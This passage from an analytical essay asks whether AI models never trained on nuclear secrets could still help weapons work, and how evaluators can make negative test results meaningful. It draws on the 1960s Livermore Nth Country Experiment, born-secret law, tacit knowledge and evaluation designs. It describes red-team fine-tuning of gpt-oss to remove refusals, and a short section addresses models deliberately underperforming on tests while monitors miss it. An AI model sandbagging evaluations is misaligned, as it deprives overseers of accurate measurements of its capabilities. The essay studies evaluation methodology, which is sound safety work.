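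These discoveries count as capabilities that emerged without further training in the sense that nobody trained Claude on a proof that didn't exist. But the models' skill at mathematics did come from training. They learned from a vast mathematical literature, and AI companies have worked hard to improve their reasoning. Khlaaf could fairly say that this is training working as intended.

The distinction offers little reassurance about secrets, though. Developers improve models' physics, mathematics and programming skills for ordinary commercial reasons, and can do so without training them on weapons. If a secret can be derived from public science, even if the derivation is long, a model could reach it with skills it learned from harmless material. On this reading of "emergent", the proofs are stronger evidence against Khlaaf's claim than the weak signal inside Evo 2, although no one has published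 an example involving nuclear weapons.

### Proteins, where the check is a laboratory

Mathematics is unusually well suited to models that reason their way to new results. Biology is less suited to them, so it is a better comparison for weapons work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins using reasoning and code, a task usually done by specialised biology models.

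In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 used the three-dimensional shapes of five target proteins to design small proteins that would bind to them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound their target, with at least one success for each of the five. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, but the comparison is rough because these were separate experiments.

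GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised models, which supplied the amino-acid sequences for its designs and chose which candidates to test. The 10.9% is therefore the result of all these models together, and it is hard to say how GPT-6.2 would have done alone.

The models did much better when they started from proteins that already worked. In a second round, they wrote new sequences for parts of existing antibodies and nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins. Of 182 redesigned nanobody sequences, 128 (70%) bound their target, as did 179 (66%) of 272 antibody fragments. A general-purpose model may be quite good at varying a known design long before it can reliably produce one from scratch.

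Even so, 10.9% is a remarkable success rate for a model that wasn't built to design proteins. As with the mathematics, the individual designs were new but probably relied on existing knowledge. The training text presumably included a great deal of published biology, and GPT-6.2 could write programs to explore possible shapes.

### When nobody can check the answer

Mathematicians could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude, because a computer had verified each step. A checker of this kind also means that a model doesn't need to be as good, since it can be wrong 650 times and still succeed, provided that the checker reliably identifies the failed attempts. This partly answers Khlaaf's worry about basic mathematics. Models can still make mistakes, but in a proof the checker catches them before they do any damage.

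Laboratory tests do the same job for proteins, but they are slower and cost more. If each design independently has a 10.9% chance of working, someone who can make and test ten of them has about a 68% chance of finding at least one that works. Someone with the same ten designs who can't test any has to pick one, and will be wrong about nine times in ten.

Most would-be weapon makers are in the second position, because no program can certify a weapon design the way Lean certifies a proof. Computer simulations can replace some of the testing, but their results depend on the measurements used as input, and for nuclear weapons some of those measurements may be secret. Weapons work also takes materials and practical skill, which reasoning alone can't supply.

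A model's mistakes are therefore a much bigger obstacle here than in mathematics. Suppose a model gives ten confident, conflicting answers to a question about weapons physics, and one is correct. A user who cannot tell which one gains little. A state programme with its own physicists and laboratories might be able to identify the correct answer and would gain more, but it would also need the model less.

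The NNSA's testers already know the right answers, so they would recognise the correct derivation among the ten and might reasonably report that Claude had produced sensitive information. Yet the same transcript could be nearly useless to an ordinary user who can't tell which derivation is correct. A positive result from people with security clearance may therefore overstate how much the model would help someone. A negative result from a short session of questions can also mislead, because the model may be able to derive more than it did in that session.

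## How much of nuclear weapons knowledge depends on secrets?

Khlaaf's objection depends on the assumption that a model with no access to nuclear secrets can provide nothing dangerous. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested a similar assumption by asking young physicists who knew no secrets to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Their design would apparently have worked. However, scholars who have studied how countries built their first weapons argue that a good design is only a small part of building one.

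### The Nth Country Experiment

By the start of 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons. American analysts called the question of who would be next the "Nth country problem". That spring the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began an experiment on this problem. Its official aim, quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, was to see whether a few capable physicists with only unclassified information could design a credible weapon, one that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

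The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the official reports, though government censors blacked out most of the text. Two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, started the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing, but they had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have inferred from an expert's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track.

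The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year, but the physicists worked part-time and took almost three years, putting in about three person-years of work. They could have finished sooner with the easier of two approaches, but they chose the harder one partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

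Dobson and Selden did not learn whether their design would work until after their final briefing at Livermore. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. A State Department notice from the time also called the design workable. The laboratory left just two facts about the experiment unclassified: that it used only unclassified sources and that it succeeded.

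Nautilus describes the physicists as a ragtag group whom the laboratory chose for their ignorance of weapons, but they were very good at physics. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not, and put these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

The physicists did not build the weapon, and they assumed that their imaginary country already had the factories and laboratories it needed. The report includes an estimate that the plants for producing nuclear material would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions. Public sources and careful reasoning were enough to design a basic weapon on paper, but apparently not a more advanced one.

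The physicists may also have benefited from leaked secrets, as they noted some "possible security leak[s]" in the open literature. This hardly matters for an AI model, whose training data may contain the same leaks.

The censors also removed the bibliography. The physicists read only unclassified works, yet the government still considers the list of those works too sensitive to publish. An AI company that wanted to filter the most useful public documents out of its training data would therefore have trouble identifying them.

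The experiment is close to a positive control for the public literature. It showed that capable people could work out a basic design from what anyone could read in the 1960s, and a current model has probably been trained on much of what physicists and engineers have published since. The experiment doesn't show that a model could do what the physicists did, but it makes it harder to put the chance at 1% just because the model wasn't trained on classified data, especially since models began to prove famous conjectures in 2026.

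Examiners who questioned Dobson and Pipkorn in their first week would have learned very little about what the two could do with three years and a library. Claude's unsuccessful first session on the Riemann hypothesis was misleading in the same way.

### Secret from the moment of conception

Dobson and his colleagues needed security clearances even though they were forbidden to see any secrets, because under US law their own design would be secret as soon as they thought of it. It would count as Restricted Data, which covers information about nuclear weapons, the material that fuels them, and nuclear energy. According to D'Agostino (2021), who interviewed the historian of secrecy Alex Wellerstein, supporters of Restricted Data thought the threat from the bomb was so unique that keeping it secret required a special legal category.

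Government information normally becomes secret when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produces it or how they worked it out. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), a discussion of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, calls this policy "constitutionally questionable" and reports that the government last applied it to privately produced information in 2001.

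The best-known dispute over the rule began in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. He had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data, as Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* points out. The government accepted that Morland's information was in the public domain, but argued that the danger came from "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

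A judge temporarily blocked the article. The government later dropped the case, and the court dismissed it without a definitive decision on the rule itself, according to the encyclopedia entry *Born secret*. The case raised the question of whether the government had leaked the secret by trying to suppress it, since readers can infer from a lawsuit that the author has found something real.

Morland's success is weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment about what documents alone can reveal, because he could question people who worked in the field. The rules at Livermore were meant to prevent that kind of help. But the government argued in court that a combination of public facts could itself be a secret. That argument is directly relevant to AI, because Stephenson could imagine a model combining public facts.

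Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* applies the born-secret rule to language models. They see "a high chance" that the law would treat a model's nuclear output as Restricted Data even if the model had put it together from public sources. With a model like Claude, whose developer keeps the weights private and can filter the answers, perhaps only the output would be secret. If a developer publishes the weights, they might be secret as soon as training put the information into them, and nobody could take them back.

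To punish someone for communicating Restricted Data, the government has to show that the person intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe the data would be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that an AI company's own warnings about weapons risks could help prove it had reason to believe this, and they quote one of Anthropic's. A company that publicly warns about the risk might therefore be easier to prosecute than one that never mentions it.

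"A high chance" seems too confident, given that the *Progressive* ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. It is safer to say that whether a model's answer is legally secret depends on what the answer contains, so a developer can't rule out secrecy by showing that it never trained the model on classified documents.

### The skill that documents leave out

The Livermore physicists produced a design, but a country also needs people who can turn a design into a weapon. That work takes explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. Riding a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge, since most people who can ride can't explain how they do it.

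In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons development depends on tacit knowledge. If the world stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers trained no successors, this knowledge would die with them, and anyone who wanted the bomb would partly have to reinvent it. They based this argument on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with designers.

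The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the evidence. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet scientists tried simply to copy it, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although British scientists had worked on the American project.

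The Soviet case is hard to interpret because the Soviet Union also had to produce its nuclear material from scratch after a devastating war. Nobody can say how much of the four years went into producing the material and how much into learning the necessary skills.

When the US government founded the Livermore laboratory in 1952, its designers had all the explicit knowledge of the older laboratory at Los Alamos, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Their first two tests still failed, and one didn't even bring down the tower that held the device. But the designers were deliberately trying out new kinds of weapon and might have done better with a proven design, so the failures are stronger evidence that innovation is difficult than that copying is difficult.

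Skilled designers are rare. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that they had only about 50 such people at the height of the Cold War. But those designers worked on one of the world's most advanced arsenals, and a crude first weapon takes less skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that their research does not rule out someone building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts, as South Africa did to some extent.

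Dennis thinks a country without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but that the lack of it is unlikely to stop the programme. This fits the Livermore experiment well. Three people can produce a credible design using a library, and then a much larger group has to learn how to make it. Frank held a similar view. When he introduced the briefings on the experiment, he said that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding than to hand over a set of blueprints.

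Tacit knowledge also includes the ability to tell a good design from a bad one. Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible, but they needed Frank, an experienced designer, to confirm it. Someone who gets a design from a language model has no such expert to ask.

### Can a model supply the skill?

The argument from tacit knowledge is reassuring about AI only if a model can't supply what the documents leave out. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute that assumption for biology in their RAND Corporation paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

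They describe a Norwegian extremist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they list the factors that make a technical project succeed and that a language model can put into words. They then talked with three models from 2024, including an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a known virus in the laboratory.

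Brent and McKelvey conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Their conversations with the models are good evidence that the models could put much of the necessary know-how into words, but weaker evidence that a beginner could follow the advice successfully. An uplift trial in a laboratory would test that more directly.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which helps in judging how far this applies to nuclear work. Physical knowledge includes the muscle memory needed to handle laboratory equipment. "Weak" tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but rarely do, like the small changes that make a published procedure work. "Communal" knowledge is spread across experts in different fields. AI assistants probably can't do much about the first kind, but they could plausibly help with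 the other two.

In biology, thousands of ordinary laboratories use the relevant techniques, so a model can pick up a lot of weak tacit knowledge from manuals, papers and online discussions. Only a small number of people in secret laboratories have the equivalent knowledge about nuclear weapons, and they can't discuss it online, so a model can't pick it up the same way. The RAND argument therefore doesn't apply to the specialised core of weapons work.

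Dennis points out that newcomers to weapons building need explicit and tacit knowledge in many supporting fields, some of which, such as metallurgy and electronics, have large civilian industries. A model could help in such fields much as it helps in biology. It might also replace some of the communal knowledge for which Los Alamos needed several thousand staff, because one model is trained on text about all these fields.

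What counts as tacit knowledge also changes over time. Dennis cites PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. If manufacturers build more skill into their equipment, a future weapons programme will need fewer such technicians, whether or not it uses a chatbot.

### The material

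The chemicals and DNA for the projects that Brent and McKelvey discuss were available to buy. Nobody can buy the material for a nuclear weapon that way, which is probably the largest difference between the two fields.

In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda argues that the bomb never had one essential secret. The scientists who built it understood this before the first test in 1945. The physics was becoming common knowledge, and there was no particular reason to think that a determined country couldn't handle the engineering. Governments have therefore tried to limit the spread of the bomb mainly by controlling the few materials that can fuel one. In countries without nuclear weapons, international inspectors check that none of this material has gone missing.

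The Frontier Model Forum also regards nuclear material as an attacker's main obstacle. Its January 2026 research update suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do. The Forum represents AI companies, which have an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Panda and the National Security Archive agree that material is the main obstacle, and the cost estimate in the Livermore report supports this view.

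If fissile material is the bottleneck, a model that can explain weapons design adds little to the danger from someone who has none, and more to the danger from a government that is already producing it. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) surveyed and interviewed experts on weapons of mass destruction over a year. They titled their nuclear section "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", and they expect gradual change over the next five to ten years, partly because AI tools need large amounts of relevant data.

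That reason supports Khlaaf, but it is less convincing for models that can work out new results. The study also relies on expert judgements, not an experiment, and it appeared before the AI discoveries of 2026. Its conclusion about newcomers may still hold, because better reasoning doesn't produce nuclear material.

### Never trained on secrets, unable to help, unable to cause harm

The dispute over Claude mixes three claims that need different evidence. To show that a model was never trained on secrets, a developer has to examine its training data. This is especially hard if "secrets" includes accidental leaks and public facts that become Restricted Data when combined.

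Whether a model can help depends on who is asking and what they are trying to do. Dobson and Selden knew no secrets, but a country with nuclear material and no weapons designers would have found them extremely helpful. A student with no laboratory would have gained almost nothing usable from their design. So the absence of secrets in the training data doesn't show that a model is unhelpful. Its developer has to test it on particular tasks, with particular users in mind.

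Even if a model is helpful, other barriers may prevent harm. The Livermore physicists had a workable design but no nuclear material, so they were no danger to anyone. Guards, inspectors and export controls provide this kind of safety, which could disappear without any change to the model, for example if someone stole enough material.

A model that is useless for weapons design could still cause harm. It might make building a weapon look easier than it is and so encourage more people to try. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* raises this risk for laboratory work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) judges that AI "may not currently enable weapon construction per se" in the nuclear field, but could help an attacker who already has radioactive material to choose targets and predict the effects.

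The Frontier Model Forum is particularly concerned about public information on nuclear sites. Civilian operators have long been open about safety and operations, which was less risky when people had to request documents and read them by hand. A model can now gather scattered details about a site's layout, suppliers and staff much faster. This requires neither classified data nor knowledge of how a weapon works, so a test could correctly find that a model lacks weapons knowledge without measuring this risk.

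## How can testers make a negative result informative?

Testers need to try a weapons test on a model that has dangerous knowledge to find out whether the test would detect it. No company can openly build such a model with nuclear secrets, so testers can build a substitute using harmless material, or build the actual model inside a classified facility. Other test designs help show why a model failed, or whether it could work out an answer nobody had taught it.

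### Two models that differ in one subject

For the cleanest control, a developer trains two models in the same way but gives only one of them documents on a chosen subject. If that model scores higher, the questions can detect at least the amount of knowledge those documents supplied. If the scores match, the testers should fix the questions before using them on any other model.

The chosen subject has to be harmless but should resemble the secret one, with specialised facts that appear in few documents and are hard to guess. The Frontier Model Forum's list of possible future projects includes nuclear-security tests that use no sensitive or classified information. A pair of this kind would show whether such a test works on the harmless subject. Whether it works equally well on the secret one depends on how closely the two subjects resemble each other, which only someone who knows the secrets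 can judge.

Pretraining a model twice is the main expense, but a developer can avoid most of it by training a single model most of the way and then finishing it in two versions. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, kept copies of their filtered and unfiltered models after 500 billion tokens, with 50 billion left. A tester could take one such copy and finish its training twice, adding the chosen documents in only one of the runs. However, the model may recall recently learned facts more easily than facts it learned early on, which would make the test look more sensitive than it is.

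O'Brien and colleagues also used filters of several strengths, which left some models with partial knowledge. These models are valuable as controls because a test that easily detects expert knowledge may miss a smaller amount.

Sometimes a developer already has two models with similar general ability, one of which was trained on less of the relevant material. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared two OpenAI models, gpt-oss and o4-mini, which do about equally well on general tests. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss on about half as much biology, so the team expected it to do worse on biology questions, but it did about as well as o4-mini.

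The team concluded that halving the data had little effect, but the questions may also have been too coarse to detect the difference. Testing two models with a larger, deliberate difference in biology training data would help to decide between these explanations, especially if the models were otherwise identical.

### Putting the missing document in the prompt

A model may fail a question because it lacks a fact or because it couldn't use the fact even if it had it. Testers can distinguish the two by putting the relevant document in the prompt and asking again. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well once they had a summary to read, so their earlier failures came from missing knowledge.

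If a model still fails when given the document, the result is more reassuring in one way, because a leak of that document wouldn't immediately make the model useful. But the next model may be better at using the document. The testers should also check that the model isn't just refusing.

One of OpenAI's biology tests comes close to this design. Biologists wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online. They also described what happened when someone carried out a step wrongly, and the model has to explain what went wrong. A model can't have memorised these procedures from the internet, so a good score must come mostly from general knowledge and skill. After checking the submissions, OpenAI kept 52 procedures with three questions each. It also had 12 experts answer one question per procedure, to compare the models with people.

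Testers of nuclear weapons knowledge could copy this approach with unpublished procedures from a harmless civilian trade. This would require little more than the experts' time. If they used real secrets, both the documents and the model's answers would have to stay in a classified facility.

However, a supplied document is a weak substitute for a positive control, because copying a fact from the prompt is much easier for a model than recalling it from its weights. Prompts that work when the document is present could still fail to bring out stored knowledge.

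### Training the model to do its worst

Testers can also train a copy of the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, then test that copy. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and train further.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing and to do better on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI kept both copies private.

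The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The trained copy beat the experts' score of about 20%, so the zero gave no indication of what the released model knew. The trained copy was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data specifically for that skill.

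OpenAI mainly used o3 for comparison, an earlier model it had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The biology copy of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the others. On four more tests from SecureBio, the two did about equally well on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

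Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is useful because it doesn't require a test that measures the threshold exactly. If o3 is below the threshold and gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, then gpt-oss is below it too. But the argument depends on the earlier judgment about o3 being correct, and on the tests being able to rank the two models.

In one set of cybersecurity exercises, AI models had to work their way through a simulated computer network. Every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints, so the exercises could not rank them. Wallace and colleagues expected that a human professional could solve all the exercises, but they had no human scores to confirm this. Without a recorded success by anyone, it is hard to say how much the zeros mean.

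The study also left out the experiment most relevant to the nuclear dispute, which was to add back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that doing so might have improved the model further. They attribute most of the gains in biology to browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests, so the study shows more clearly what a user with an internet connection could get out of gpt-oss than what further knowledge would add.

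A tester could report how many training examples a model needs before it passes. This is more informative than a single failure because a little training can sometimes make a large difference. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether small language models could work out the concept of zero in simple arithmetic. The models failed when simply asked, but improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples that included zero. Models that had already learned language needed about half as many examples.

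For nuclear knowledge, a developer could train a copy of the model on all the public information that seems relevant and test it again. If that copy also failed, the negative result would apply to well-prepared users as well as casual ones, though still not to someone who had secret information. The trained copy might also produce answers that the law treats as secret, so the developer would be wise to do the work with the government.

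### Asking for discoveries from after a cutoff date

None of these designs directly tests whether a model can work out something new. Such a test requires a fact that the model can't have read but the graders already know. History can supply such facts if the model's training data stops early enough.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they propose asking it to come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. They also quote a harder challenge from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on data up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

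Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text some example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write others. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved only a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, a model given a program that encoded messages wrote one that decoded them by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The team thinks this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but a single changed character is weak evidence.

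A failure would be hard to interpret, because these models are weak in general. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, with the same design and the same amount of computing. The twin did better on average, even on questions that someone in 1930 could have answered. Poor transcription is part of the problem. *Introducing talkie* reports that models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learn only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. So if talkie failed to invent the helicopter, a version trained on better transcriptions might still succeed.

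If the model succeeded, the team would have to show that its training data contained no text from after the 1930 cutoff. The 13-billion-weight model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although its data was supposed to end in 1930.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to measure such leaks. They trained a model called TypewriterLM on text up to 1913, then asked it and several similar models about events from 1700 to 2025. They point out that a model's failure to recall later events is informative only if the model can recall earlier ones. Recall of the earlier events is in effect a positive control.

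An older model, TimeCapsuleLLM, recalled none of 1,350 events after its cutoff, but it could give correct information about only 0.5% of the events before its cutoff. It would probably have failed to recall the later events even if they had leaked into its training data. The better version of TypewriterLM recalled 20.3% of earlier events and 0.6% of later ones by the same lenient standard. If it recalls leaked events as easily as earlier ones, about 3% of the later events (0.6 divided by 20.3) had leaked. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one stray document and so be harder to recall.

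Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks to old journals. Their filter apparently used the year a series began, so it let in much later volumes. As a result, TypewriterLM learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. An AI company could miss a leaked nuclear document through a similarly ordinary mistake in its records.

It would be easier to ask a current model to pretend that it doesn't know what happened next, but the model may then succeed by remembering the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of this with a 20-billion-weight OpenAI model. The model had to pick the real reinterpretation from two explanations of episodes such as the discovery of dark energy. It chose correctly 87% of the time when the episodes had their usual names and 48% of the time when the names were disguised. Guessing would give 50%. There were only five episodes, two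 of them invented, and the model got the one about relativity right every time, even in disguise. Still, a tester who used only the named versions would have greatly overestimated the model's judgment.

Another inexpensive method is to move the cutoff date. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports an astronomy pilot in which GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, proposed research questions as if it were writing at various past dates. If the model was relying on memory, later papers should have answered fewer of its questions once the date passed the end of its training. The share stayed about the same, but the questions were so broad that later papers engaged with 92% to 98% of them at every date. Memory therefore had little chance to make a difference, and this test, too, may have been unable to give a positive result.

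Models couldn't have recalled the mathematical proofs of 2026, since nobody had the answers beforehand. The proofs are therefore stronger evidence that models can derive new results than anything from the historical models. A good historical model would add a comparison across subjects, including those where progress depends on experiments. That might help an evaluator estimate how likely a model is to derive a secret in physics, but it wouldn't identify which secrets the model could derive.

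### A control that knows real secrets

The government could give a copy of a model real secrets inside a classified facility and see whether its testers can find them. No public account describes such a test. The NNSA may have run one privately, but its published work with Anthropic mentions only red-teaming and the classifier.

Classified computer systems that can run AI models already exist. NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos. NNSA (2026) describes a new cloud, set up with Amazon Web Services, as the first authorised across the agency to process secret Restricted Data. Both announcements concern scientific and engineering work, and neither mentions testing models for dangerous knowledge.

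The simplest version would put a secret document in the model's prompt and have a second team question the model. This would show whether the team asks about the right things and whether the graders recognise a correct answer, but not whether the team can draw out knowledge the model learned in training.

To make a positive control that has learned the secret material, the government would have to fine-tune a copy of the model on secret documents. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was planning something similar for military use. Companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train models on classified data in accredited data centres. Until then, models could read such data but not learn from it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and start with unclassified material to see how well the models did. A model trained this way on nuclear data would be a ready-made positive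 control, although the plan's examples are surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

The testers shouldn't know which copy of the model has been taught the secrets. One group could prepare an ordinary copy and a copy fine-tuned on the secrets, and another could question both and report what it found. If the second group recovered most of the planted facts from the fine-tuned copy, a negative result on the ordinary copy would be much stronger evidence that it lacks such knowledge. The drawback is that the fine-tuned weights may themselves be secret, and the government would have to guard or destroy them.

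The U.S. Congress could pay for such work. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), a July bill, would direct the NNSA to set up a programme for testing advanced AI. Its sponsors want the national laboratories to check whether models generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass safeguards or behave deceptively, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

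### A model that holds back

Even a good control can't rule out that the model under test is doing badly on purpose, because the control may have been trying when the tested model wasn't. Testers therefore need a separate check for deliberate underperformance. That check needs its own positive control, a model that the testers know is holding back, because the check can miss deliberate errors. In OpenAI's experience with Astra, the monitor missed most of them.

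### An example with a harmless secret

Suppose a museum owns a clockmaker's private notebooks, which nobody has published or scanned. Testers want to know whether a new AI model has somehow learned what is in them. They write 200 questions whose answers appear in the notebooks, each with four options that look equally plausible to someone who hasn't read them.

As a control, the testers fine-tune an older model on the notebooks. They test it before and after this training, then test the new target model. They ask every question twice, first with no documents and then with the relevant page in the prompt.

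| Model | No documents | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Control, before training | 26% | 91% |
| Control, after training | 80% | 93% |
| Target | 25% | 92% |

The control scored no better than chance before training, so the questions don't reveal their answers. After training it scored 80%, which shows that the test can detect knowledge of the notebooks. The target scored 92% with the page in the prompt, which shows that it can understand the questions and doesn't refuse to answer them.

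The control's 80% score includes some lucky guesses. If the control knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, its score would be k + 0.25(1 − k), which equals 0.80 when k is about 73%. Either the control failed to learn the rest of the notebooks, or it learned them and the test failed to bring them out.

The target got 50 of the 200 questions right, which is the average score for guessing. It could still have known a few answers and guessed badly on the others. If it had known more than about 14 answers, it would have scored higher than 50 at least 95% of the time. So the testers can be 95% confident that it could produce no more than about 7% of the answers.

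To be cautious, testers could assume that the control learned everything and that the test brought out only 73% of it. If the target's knowledge is just as hard to bring out, the limit rises from 7% to about 9.6% (7 divided by 0.73).

The testers may then claim that the target, tested without documents and with the prompts they used, very probably had stored less than a tenth of the tested facts. This assumes that the target was trying and that its knowledge was as easy to bring out as the control's. The second assumption is weaker, because the control had just studied the notebooks, while the target could only have picked up their contents from scattered text.

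The testers cannot claim that the target knows nothing about the notebooks. Another control, trained on only a tenth of them, would get about 61 questions right on average, which is also roughly the lowest score that the testers could confidently distinguish from guessing. The test would therefore miss this control about half the time. If a tenth of the notebooks were enough to build the clock, the testers would need more questions, or better ones.

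The testers also shouldn't claim that the target couldn't work out how the clockmaker did it. Some answers, such as the length of a pendulum, follow largely from physics, while others, such as the name of a supplier, can't be derived from anything else. The testers should score these two kinds of question separately and give the target several days, a computer and many attempts at the questions whose answers can be derived. The 80% control doesn't help judge that longer test, because it had read the answers. A better control would be a clockmaker who had never seen the notebooks.

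### What to disclose

To interpret a negative result, readers first need to know what the developer knew about the training data. "The model saw no classified documents" could mean that someone searched the data and found none, or only that nobody put any in on purpose, which gives much less reason for confidence. The developer should describe any filter it used and how often that filter missed documents in testing.

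Testers should report which tools the model had, especially web search and the ability to run programs, and whether they supplied any documents. They should describe the elicitation effort in enough detail for someone else to judge it: how many people worked on it and for how many hours, how long the model could work on a problem, whether it was a helpful-only version, and whether anyone trained it further. They should also explain how they checked for deliberate underperformance.

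The developer should report the control's score next to the model's score and describe how the testers made the control and how much weapons knowledge it had. If there was no control, the developer should say so.

Readers need to know who graded the answers, whether the graders had access to the correct answers, and whether they knew which model had written each response. In a test of nuclear weapons knowledge, the questions and answers have to stay secret, but the government could probably still publish a rounded score for the control model without revealing which facts it had learned.

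## Should a capability threshold apply to a model that never saw the data?

After testing, the developer uses its capability thresholds to decide whether the model needs more safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both used to have thresholds that covered nuclear weapons, but neither does now.

### What the frameworks cover

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and its two weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. According to the policy's list of updates, Anthropic added a CBRN threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The policy doesn't explain why its thresholds no longer cover nuclear weapons.

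A nuclear danger could still fall under another of Anthropic's thresholds, for models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The company lists weapons development among the relevant fields, but for now it tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. A model that could replace a weapons laboratory would be far more capable than one that could help a few physicists with a first design, so a model might become dangerous long before it reached this threshold.

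OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons are a "Research Category", which the company studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. The model must have a plausible route to causing the harm, the ability must be measurable, and the harm must be on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

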